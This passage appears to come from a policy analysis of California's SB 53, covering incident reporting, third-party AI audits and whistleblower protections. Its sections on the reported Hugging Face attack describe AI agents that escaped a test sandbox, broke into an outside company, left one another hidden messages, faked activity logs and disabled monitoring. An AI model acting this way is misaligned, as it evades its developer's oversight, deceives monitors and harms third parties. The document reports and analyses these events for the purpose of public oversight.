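The time a law needs to take effect is a problem for anyone who shares Woodside's fears. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028. An urgency measure can take effect at once, but it needs two-thirds of each house. SB 53 won more than two-thirds of each house, but its authors had already removed nearly everything that resembled direct control.

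## Reporting incidents to the state

SB 53 requires safety frameworks, which describe what a company plans to do about danger. It also requires companies to tell an authority within a fixed time when certain things go wrong. These incident reports give officials a way to find out whether the plans worked.

California's reporting rules had their first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. State officials decided that SB 53 did not require a report.

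### Learning from accidents and near misses

Newsom's working group recommended adverse event reporting, which means collecting reports of harmful events, and often of near misses, to look for patterns. The term comes from medicine. Drug companies must tell the federal Food and Drug Administration about serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days, while doctors and patients may report them voluntarily. The working group wanted a similar mix for AI, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It argued that this combination "maximally grows the evidence base", and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the passage to legislators.

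The main benefit of incident reporting is information about harms that nobody anticipated before a model's release. Reporting can also push developers to fix problems early and help companies and governments coordinate their responses.

Aviation shows why reporting near misses matters. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew narrowly avoided a Virginia mountain after misunderstanding an ambiguous approach procedure. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA flight hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The federal government then created a national system for reporting near misses. NASA runs it, so pilots can admit mistakes to an agency that has no power to punish them.

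Reporting also requires companies to investigate events and write them up, and the state to employ people who can tell an important report from a trivial one. A broad definition of an incident can produce more reports than officials can review, while a narrow one can exclude the most useful warnings. Voluntary reporting is also far from complete. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported.

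### Who reports and what the state does next

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, though only large developers face civil penalties if they don't. Members of the public may also report them, which would include a company that had been attacked. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. Businesses that only use or host a model have no duty to report.

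The report can be very short. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it gives the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Developers and the public can file reports confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

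The public will see only an anonymized yearly summary, which Cal OES must start sending to the legislature and the governor in 2027. Because the law covers so few companies, Cal OES may find it hard to say anything specific about an incident without revealing whose model was involved.

After reviewing a report, Cal OES may pass it to the governor, the legislature, another state agency or the federal government. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to investigate. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law.

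### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Legislators narrowed all four between July and September 2025, as two analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection show. The committee said in September that some of them now covered only events that "actually result in harm".

| Kind of incident | Key words in SB 53 | What the July 2025 draft covered |
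|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered model weights | Unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration "that results in death or bodily injury" | Any unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration |
| Catastrophic harm | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | The same words, with a broader definition of the risk |
| Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Also damage to money or property |
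| Deception of the developer | "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", showing "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Deception with no need to show increased risk |

Stolen weights or loss of control count as an incident if even one person is injured, but a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that escaped its developer's control and caused $900 million in damage without hurting anyone would not meet any of the three definitions based on harm.

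Deception is the only kind of reportable incident that doesn't require harm. Deception during tests "designed to elicit this behavior" is exempt, so that a company can check whether a model will deceive it without having to report every positive result.

### How fast a developer must report

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The committee expected them to report these incidents to Cal OES too, within the usual 15 days.

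New York gives developers only 72 hours to report any critical safety incident. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets four deadlines, depending on the type of harm. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rules | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
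| New York (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The EU code allows more time to report a death than a cybersecurity breach. A breach can spread to other systems within hours, so early warning is especially valuable, and it may take longer to establish that a model contributed to someone's death.

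A short deadline helps officials contain an incident and warn other potential victims, but the first report may be wrong. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained to the committee that developers might not know all the facts even after 15 days. That is a good reason to let developers add facts later, but a weak reason to delay the first report. SB 53 requires only a brief statement and lets the developer amend it. The EU code goes further and requires regular updates and a final report.

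California's 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, which makes it less useful than it looks. Suppose a terrorist group stole a frontier model's weights and the developer learned that the group was about to use them in an attack. Nobody would have been hurt yet, so the theft would not be a critical safety incident, and SB 53 would not require the developer to warn anyone. Most companies would surely call the police anyway, but an emergency deadline should cover this case.

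### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran the test in an isolated environment and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions over a few hours.

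Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing where it came from. It announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. When KQED published its article that week, it was still unclear whether the models had taken customer or partner data.

In late August, the AI research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. It found that OpenAI's agents, models that work on tasks with little supervision, had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

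That history makes it hard to say when the reporting period would have started. OpenAI might have "discovered" the incident when it first saw something odd, when it realized that its models had reached the internet, or when it connected them to Hugging Face. If the period started on the last of these dates, OpenAI told the public sooner than SB 53 would have required it to tell the state, but if it started in May, OpenAI was weeks late. SB 53 set no deadline if the attack was not a critical safety incident.

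### Why the state said no report was due

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He was clearly right about the three kinds of incident that are reportable only if they involve harm.

The rule on stolen weights does not apply, because there is no sign that unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights injured anyone.

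Catastrophic harm is a closer fit for the attack on Hugging Face. The definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks with "no meaningful human oversight" and models that evade their developer's control, and the attack fits both descriptions. But it killed nobody, and no public estimate of the damage is near $1 billion.

The incident was also a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but it caused no known bodily injury. The 2025 amendments probably excluded it. The July draft included loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and a company whose servers had been hacked could easily show some financial loss.

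Deception is the hardest to rule out, because faking activity logs looks like a deceptive way to subvert monitoring. The law's exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed that test to measure hacking ability and had not asked its agents to escape or falsify their logs. The exception clearly fits an earlier case in which a researcher challenged Anthropic's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system, at least if the model had to deceive Anthropic to do it.

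Finally, the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that the agents were only cheating on a test and did limited damage. The counterargument is that hundreds of agents hid their activity and attacked an outside company, and that the same behavior aimed at a hospital or a power grid could be catastrophic. The counterargument seems stronger, but the statute does not specify how to measure an increase in risk, and no court has interpreted it.

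Snow also testified about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs, so his answer may have been reasonable given the evidence he had. But a Cal OES spokesperson later defended the result, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report on "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company".

### A smaller escape and a larger disaster

The day before OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped from an isolated environment and posted something to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The table compares these two incidents with an invented disaster in which an unsupervised frontier model escapes its developer's control and disables hospital computers, killing 60 patients.

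| Kind of incident | Post on GitHub | Attack on Hugging Face | Attack on hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered model weights | No | No | No |
| Catastrophic harm | No | No | Yes |
| Loss of control | No, because nobody was hurt | No, because nobody was hurt | Yes |
| Deception of the developer | Probably not | Arguable | Only if the model deceived its developer |
| Is a report due? | Probably not | No, according to Cal OES | Yes, and within 24 hours if patients are still in danger |

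SB 53 covers the hospital attack, but the developer would probably have no duty to report the 60 deaths if criminals had directed the model throughout. Humans would then have been supervising the model, and it would not have been evading anyone's control, so the deaths would not count as the result of a catastrophic risk or a loss of control. The July 2025 draft would have come closer to covering this case because it included models that "assist in a cyberattack", but it also required more than 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

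Even without SB 53, police and journalists would hear about an attack on hospitals. A company could much more easily keep a model's escape secret if it hurt nobody, so a legal duty to report would add the most information in such cases.

### Was the narrow definition a mistake?

Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local, "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047." That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Those included a model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested, and a critical failure of the controls on a model. OpenAI could still have disputed that the attack increased the risk, but the attack fits SB 1047's definition much better than SB 53's.

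Wiener has spoken more favorably of SB 53 on other occasions. In July he told KQED that he still considered it a strong law and that he had worked hard with Governor Newsom to produce a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign. His two comments are compatible if he thinks SB 53 was the best law he could get at the time.

There are good reasons for a narrow definition. AI companies deal with attempted hacks, software failures and strange model behavior all the time, and an agency that received a report on each one might miss the few that mattered. Death and injury are also easier to identify than an increase in risk, so developers can tell more easily what they have to report. And officials could hear about the attack without a report under SB 53, since OpenAI told Bloomberg it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities.

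These are better arguments against reporting everything than against reporting this incident. The Cal OES spokesperson described the attack as a cybersecurity incident "involving an AI company", but the company's own models carried out the attack, and a law on frontier AI should address that kind of event. The legislature also wrote in SB 53's findings that timely reports would inform officials of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", but a reporting duty that usually begins only after someone is hurt does little to inform them of emerging risks.

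California's data breach law can put a heavier duty on the victim of such an attack than SB 53 puts on the developer. If OpenAI's models had taken Californians' unencrypted personal data, Hugging Face might have had to notify those people, but SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to tell Cal OES about it.

New York's shorter deadline would not have helped, because its law copies California's four kinds of incident and a developer in the same position could still argue that it has nothing to report. The EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the incident better, since it includes cyberattacks and does not require an injury.

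### California's suit against OpenAI

California acted against OpenAI without needing an incident report. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company over a series of incidents, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

The first of the suit's two main claims is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, which in California law means a condition that harms or endangers a whole community or a large number of people. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, putting the public and critical infrastructure at risk (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable"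 because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, NPR).

Bonta's other claim is deception. He argues that OpenAI promised safety and security while building models that ignore instructions, cheat on tasks, hide their misbehavior and attack other companies. He also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. That episode may be a better candidate for an SB 53 report than the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were in use inside the company rather than in a test designed to make them deceive it. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

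Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. Both remedies could be much stronger than SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The two claims also do not depend on whether the attack met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework to identify when agents act against its instructions or goals. He added that the company would keep working with the attorney general's office on industry-wide safety standards.

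Pointing out that other labs have the same problem would do little to defend OpenAI against a claim that it endangered the public, though it may make a court reluctant to impose special rules on one company. OpenAI's published reports could help it more, since a company that openly describes its models' misbehavior is harder to accuse of hiding it. The state will probably focus on what OpenAI promised before those reports came out.

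Public nuisance claims against companies have had mixed results in California. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a finding that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021 a judge in Orange County rejected nuisance claims by several local governments against opioid manufacturers. Lead paint was already in thousands of homes, but much of the harm Bonta describes has not happened yet, so he will have to persuade the court that the danger to the public is serious enough without it.

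A lawsuit is also a slow way to learn about an incident. Bonta complained that the true extent of OpenAI's violations was unknown because of its "lack of transparency". His subpoena and the suit may eventually produce far more information than a short report to Cal OES would have, but they began after the attack was public. They do not help officials learn of incidents that companies don't disclose.

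### Proposals to change the definition

In August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*; Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Such an amendment could take many forms and would not necessarily make more incidents reportable.

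SB 53's incident reporting rules are harder to update than other parts of the law, which a Newsom spokesperson told Mission Local "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The legislature would have to add any new kinds of incident, because SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to do so. The Department of Technology's yearly advice on definitions does not have to cover critical safety incidents.

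The simplest amendment would restore the July 2025 wording on loss of control, so that property damage counted. It would probably cover another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not the post on GitHub. Legislators could cover both by requiring a report whenever a frontier model gets out of a test environment or enters an outside system without permission. That would produce more reports, some of them trivial, so Cal OES would need a way to sort them. In their report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues write that how to sort incident information is one of the choices California has to make as it implements SB 53, and conclude that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

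AB 1 would let Cal OES issue emergency orders to contain critical safety incidents. Mowshowitz says the bill would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". But if legislators grant this power without broadening the definition of a critical safety incident, the agency might be unable to use it in another case like Hugging Face.

Cal OES does not appear to have published any figures on the reports it has received. Mission Local found that SB 53, which did not cover the Hugging Face attack, also did not cover incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta entered other organizations' systems, or one in May in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no company's models met the reporting thresholds when the law passed. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying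 with SB 53.

The agency's first yearly report, due in 2027, may include the number of critical safety incidents that developers reported. If that number is zero, readers will not be able to tell whether developers had no incidents or failed to report them.

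## Checking developers' claims: outside evaluators and whistleblowers

Under SB 53, developers test their own models, judge the results by their own frameworks, and report whether they followed those frameworks. Outsiders have two main ways to check what a developer tells them. An independent evaluator can examine the model or the company's records, and an employee can reveal something the company left out.

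SB 53 does not require independent evaluation, and a large developer that used no outside assessors could comply by disclosing that fact. The law does more for whistleblowers, though it protects only some of a developer's staff.

### Four jobs called auditing

People use the word "audit" for at least four jobs, which need different kinds of access and support different conclusions.

| Job | Question | Access needed | What a pass would show |
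|---|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | What can the model do? | The model, preferably including a version without safety filters, and enough time and computing power | The testers did not find a dangerous ability with the methods they tried |
| Compliance audit | Did the company follow its own framework? | Internal test results, records of decisions, and staff to interview | The company kept its promises, however modest they were |
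| Framework review | Are the promises good enough? | The unredacted framework and risk assessments, and evidence that the safeguards work | The reviewers found the remaining risk acceptable by whatever standard they used |
| Certification of auditors | Is the auditor competent and independent? | The auditor's qualifications, methods, finances and past reports | The auditor is fit to do the work, which says nothing about any particular model |

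Capability tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. Testers who can use only the public product learn how well its safety filters work, but not what someone could do after stealing the weights and removing the filters.

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its framework required. A compliance auditor with access to OpenAI's internal records could have established which safeguards the company applied and how it judged the model's autonomy. But the auditor would still have had to interpret an ambiguous sentence in the framework.

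A company can also pass a compliance audit because it promised very little. The Future of Life Institute criticized xAI for lacking a release procedure. A compliance auditor could not fault xAI for this, because its framework did not promise one, but someone reviewing the framework itself could.

### Scale, diversity and independence

Bommasani and colleagues gave three reasons to involve outsiders in testing AI models. Thousands of researchers are willing to look for flaws, many more than any company employs. These researchers have a wider range of backgrounds and skills, so they think of different things to test. They also have less to lose from a bad result than a company that has paid to develop a model and wants to sell it.

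Older cases of algorithm auditing support these reasons. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) reports that in 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping tool favored white faces over Black ones. Twitter had tested the tool for bias before release and found none, but later confirmed the users' finding. In the 1980s, an audit of the booking system that American Airlines provided to other airlines and travel agents found that it listed American's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that this advantage was the competitive reason for building the system, so the company had little reason to disclose the bias itself.

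Hiring one auditor provides some independence but little scale or diversity. Achieving those requires many researchers who are free to test models without asking the developer first. Companies' terms of service can discourage this, because a researcher who tries to make a model misbehave may lose access to it. The working group therefore recommended a safe harbor, meaning legal protection for people who test models in good faith, but SB 53 does not include one.

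### Objections to requiring audits

The most practical objection is that there are too few qualified evaluators. Not many people can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and AI companies compete to hire them. But only a handful of companies are large frontier developers, so the first audits would not need many auditors. Checking records against written promises also uses skills that accountants and security auditors already have. The shortage is a stronger objection to mandatory capability testing than to compliance audits.

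There is also no settled standard for a safe model. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, warns that tests often fail to measure what their designers intended, that it is hard to predict how people will use a system, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. A compliance audit partly avoids this problem because the auditor checks the company against its own framework. That works for a promise to run a particular test before release, but much less well for OpenAI's promise to make a "holistic judgment" about a model's abilities.

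In 2024, Anthropic expected the law to eventually require outside testing, but it favored developing standards slowly and thought it was not yet clear what to test for. By June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release. This change weakens the claim that the industry considers testing premature, although it is harder to agree on how much of each danger is acceptable than on which dangers to test for.

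Conflicts of interest are harder to resolve. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that AI safety claims still depend on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies choose. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan measured this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom factories had chosen and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.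 Smoke is much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, so an AI auditor would have even more room to be lenient.

The Federation proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund AI evaluators, making them less dependent on developers. Government testers do not need developers' fees either, but they can come under political pressure. Staff at CAISI, the Commerce Department's supposedly independent AI testing center, had to start reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

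The last objection is that every outsider with access to an unreleased model or a company's security plans is another person who might leak them or lose them to a hacker. Dangerous tests can also go wrong. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test that OpenAI ran, and a small nonprofit running the same test might have had weaker defenses.

Developers can limit this risk by having evaluators work on the company's premises and computers. An evaluator rarely needs a copy of the weights, and a compliance auditor may not need to use the model. Anthropic's proposed rules, quoted in the same Assembly committee analysis, would give evaluators the company's most capable models, its unredacted risk report and answers to their questions. The evaluators could not copy or disclose confidential information, but they would publish a review and could criticize the company freely.

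### How audits dropped out of two laws and entered a third

Wiener's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026 to check their compliance. The attorney general could have asked for the unredacted audit report, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex, a legislative database. In July 2025, Wiener added audits to SB 53 that would have begun in 2030, but they were cut that September, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York also dropped audits from the RAISE Act.

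Illinois requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. Most of the law takes effect a year earlier, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay gives evaluators about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Like California, Illinois sets no detailed safety standard, so auditors will have little to measure a developer against except the law's general duties and the developer's own framework. Their work will probably resemble a compliance audit more than a judgment that a model is safe.

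The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI focuses on capability testing. Developers that sign it promise to have qualified outsiders test their most powerful models for each major risk, with two exceptions. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

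These exceptions make the code easier to follow while evaluators are scarce, but both depend heavily on the developer's judgment. A company that did not want outside testing could classify a new model as a minor update or set qualifications that few evaluators meet, although EU officials could challenge either decision. Illinois dealt with the shortage by delaying its audits, which gives evaluators a date to prepare for. The EU code does more for independent researchers. Developers promise to give some of them free access after release and not to retaliate if they test responsibly and publish their findings.

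### SB 813 and voluntary verification

Newsom signed two laws on outside evaluators on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813 by Senator Jerry McNerney, takes effect in January 2027 and creates a state designation for expert evaluators, called independent verification organizations. Developers do not have to hire one, and McNerney describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework".

The first version would have given developers a strong reason to take part. If an approved private body certified a company's AI, the company would have been immune from civil lawsuits over harm the AI caused, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). By June 2026, the bill had dropped the immunity and would instead have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for systems that went well beyond it. The final version has no commission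 and does not require the state to write safety standards.

Under the final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating evaluators. The agency must consider evaluators' technical expertise, how they assess risk, and whether they are independent of the companies they examine. Evaluators may accept market-rate fees from those companies, but the fees cannot depend on the results. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending evaluators over conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

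The rule on fees prevents the crudest kind of bribery, but it does not stop a company from choosing a lenient evaluator or replacing a strict one, which was the problem in Gujarat.

Under the final version of SB 813, an audit of an AI system to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from the system. Suppose a patient sues a developer after its model gives a hospital bad advice. Under the first version, a certificate could have ended the case. Under the final version, the developer can present the audit as evidence that it was careful, and the patient can argue that the auditor missed the problem or that the developer ignored a warning. Failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make a company liable.

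This gives a careful developer some reason to volunteer for an audit, but it could deter others, because an audit creates a written record of weaknesses that a patient's lawyer might later obtain. A company that expects an audit to find problems may choose not to have one, and a voluntary law cannot require it to.

### AB 1405 and the registry of auditors

The other law, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, sets rules for the auditors. It requires the Government Operations Agency to create a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

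SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a researcher who only tests whether a model can write malicious software would probably not need to register.

Registered auditors must give the company a signed report and must turn down work if a financial or personal relationship could reasonably be expected to affect their judgment. But legislators weakened one of the independence rules. Earlier versions of the bill barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The final version specifically prohibits seeking or accepting a job only during the audit, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The general rule on conflicts might still exclude a recent employee, but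 an auditor can now join a company soon after giving it a favorable report.

The law also exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its reporting and independence rules, since the state accountancy board already regulates them. This may help large accounting firms enter the market quickly, but experience with financial records does not qualify anyone to judge a test of whether an AI model can help make biological weapons.

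The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate that running the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the bill. Registration fees are meant to help pay for the registry, but fees high enough to cover the full cost could keep out small nonprofits and university groups.

### Order N-9-26 and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom decided their deadlines were too late. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated 18 September, cites AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and people who had apparently tried to use AI to make biological weapons. It moved the SB 813 deadline up from January 2028 to May 2027, and the deadline for setting up the AB 1405 registry from January 2029 to December 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors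 presumably still starts in 2029, because a governor cannot change a date in a statute.

The order also told the Government Operations Agency to advise Newsom by 16 November on whether four changes to state law were feasible and likely to work:

- placing designated verification organizations inside large developers' labs for regular audits
- having outsiders verify safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
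- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with outsiders checking that it keeps working
- expanding the definition of critical safety incidents to include recent losses of control.

LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) observed that this revived parts of SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

Newsom released the agency's recommendations on 18 November. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the scholars Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on them as outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations would require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. They would also expand incident reporting, require verified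 plans for shutting models down, and let the state order a shutdown in an emergency. Another recommendation, not among the four changes listed in the order, would let the state limit AI systems that design their own successors.

The recommendations also changed who would set the standards. The September order had asked about checking companies' documents against standards that a verification organization considered adequate. In November, the agency proposed that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. If the legislature agreed, evaluators could report when a company fell short of a public rule, and a company could no longer pass just by promising little. But the state would first have to write the standards that SB 813 left unwritten, for a technology that experts still struggle to measure.

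None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Newsom also planned another executive order so that agencies could prepare for new AI safety laws before the legislature passed them (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026). AB 1, the first bill to take up the idea of evaluators inside labs, would have the state assign them, which would prevent companies from choosing a lenient auditor.

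Developers may have auditors before California requires them. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The promises are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

### Whom SB 53 protects

Evaluators usually see only what a company agrees to show them. An employee may know that the company left a test out of its report, or that managers overruled the safety team. But employees who speak up can lose their jobs, and AI companies have sometimes had other ways to keep them quiet. In 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologized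 and dropped the terms.

California already had a general whistleblower law that protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. It does not help much if a company does something dangerous but legal, which is quite possible in a new industry with few rules. The working group therefore suggested protecting reports of serious danger even when nobody had broken a law.

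The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds a chapter to the state's Labor Code that protects only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer of any size may not punish these employees for a protected disclosure or use a contract to prevent one.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The employee does not have to be right. But the threshold for a catastrophic risk is so high that reasonably fearing a model might kill 20 people would not be enough unless the company had also violated the law.

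Covered employees can report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, and the company must send monthly updates on what it is doing about the report.

The table applies these rules and the general whistleblower law to some invented cases.

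| Who speaks up | What they report | To whom | Probably protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety tester on staff | A lawful release that could cause a catastrophe | Attorney general | Yes, by SB 53 |
| The same tester | The same danger | A journalist | No |
| The same tester | The same danger | Cal OES | Not by SB 53, which does not list Cal OES as a channel |
| A marketing employee | A false public statement about the safety framework | Attorney general | Yes, by the general law |
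| A marketing employee | A lawful release that could cause a catastrophe | Attorney general | No |
| A contractor who tests models | A lawful release that could cause a catastrophe | Attorney general | No |

The omission of Cal OES is odd, since any member of the public can report an incident there. An employee who wants SB 53's protection would be safer going to the attorney general.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. This demanding standard makes the protections stronger than the narrow definition of a covered employee might suggest. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly anonymized summary of the reports received from covered employees.

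### Did late amendments weaken the protection?

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, December 2025) criticized the late amendments for narrowing who qualified for protection and weakening safeguards that critics had wanted. The clearest example is that the amendments removed contractors. The EU's general whistleblower directive, which the AI Act applies to violations of its own rules, protects contractors, former employees and job applicants.

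"Illusion" is too strong a word for safety staff, who gained real rights. It is also too strong for other employees who report a violation of SB 53, because the general law already protected them. The criticism is fairer for people outside safety roles who discover a serious danger that breaks no law. An engineer who maintains a company's servers might be the first to notice a model behaving strangely, but could have trouble proving that the job included managing critical safety risks.

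There is a case for limiting which workers SB 53 protects, because frontier developers have thousands of employees and hold secrets that competitors and foreign governments want, and people who work on safety are the most likely to understand a warning sign. But the law already protects secrets by restricting where employees can take their concerns. A contractor who confidentially tells the attorney general about a danger exposes no more than a covered employee who does the same.

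Leaving contractors out of SB 53's whistleblower protections also weakens independent evaluation, because the outside evaluators a developer hires are usually contractors. If they reported a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, SB 53 would not stop the developer from canceling their contract. AB 1405 prohibits registered auditing firms from retaliating against their own employees for whistleblowing, but it does not prevent a developer from dropping the firm.

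## The objection that state laws form a costly patchwork

Illinois requires audits that California and New York do not, and New York's law has no whistleblower rules. A developer that sells its models in all three states has to obey all three laws. Critics call a set of differing state laws a patchwork, and they expect this one to grow. Their argument has five premises:

1. Many states will pass AI laws.
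2. Those laws will differ.
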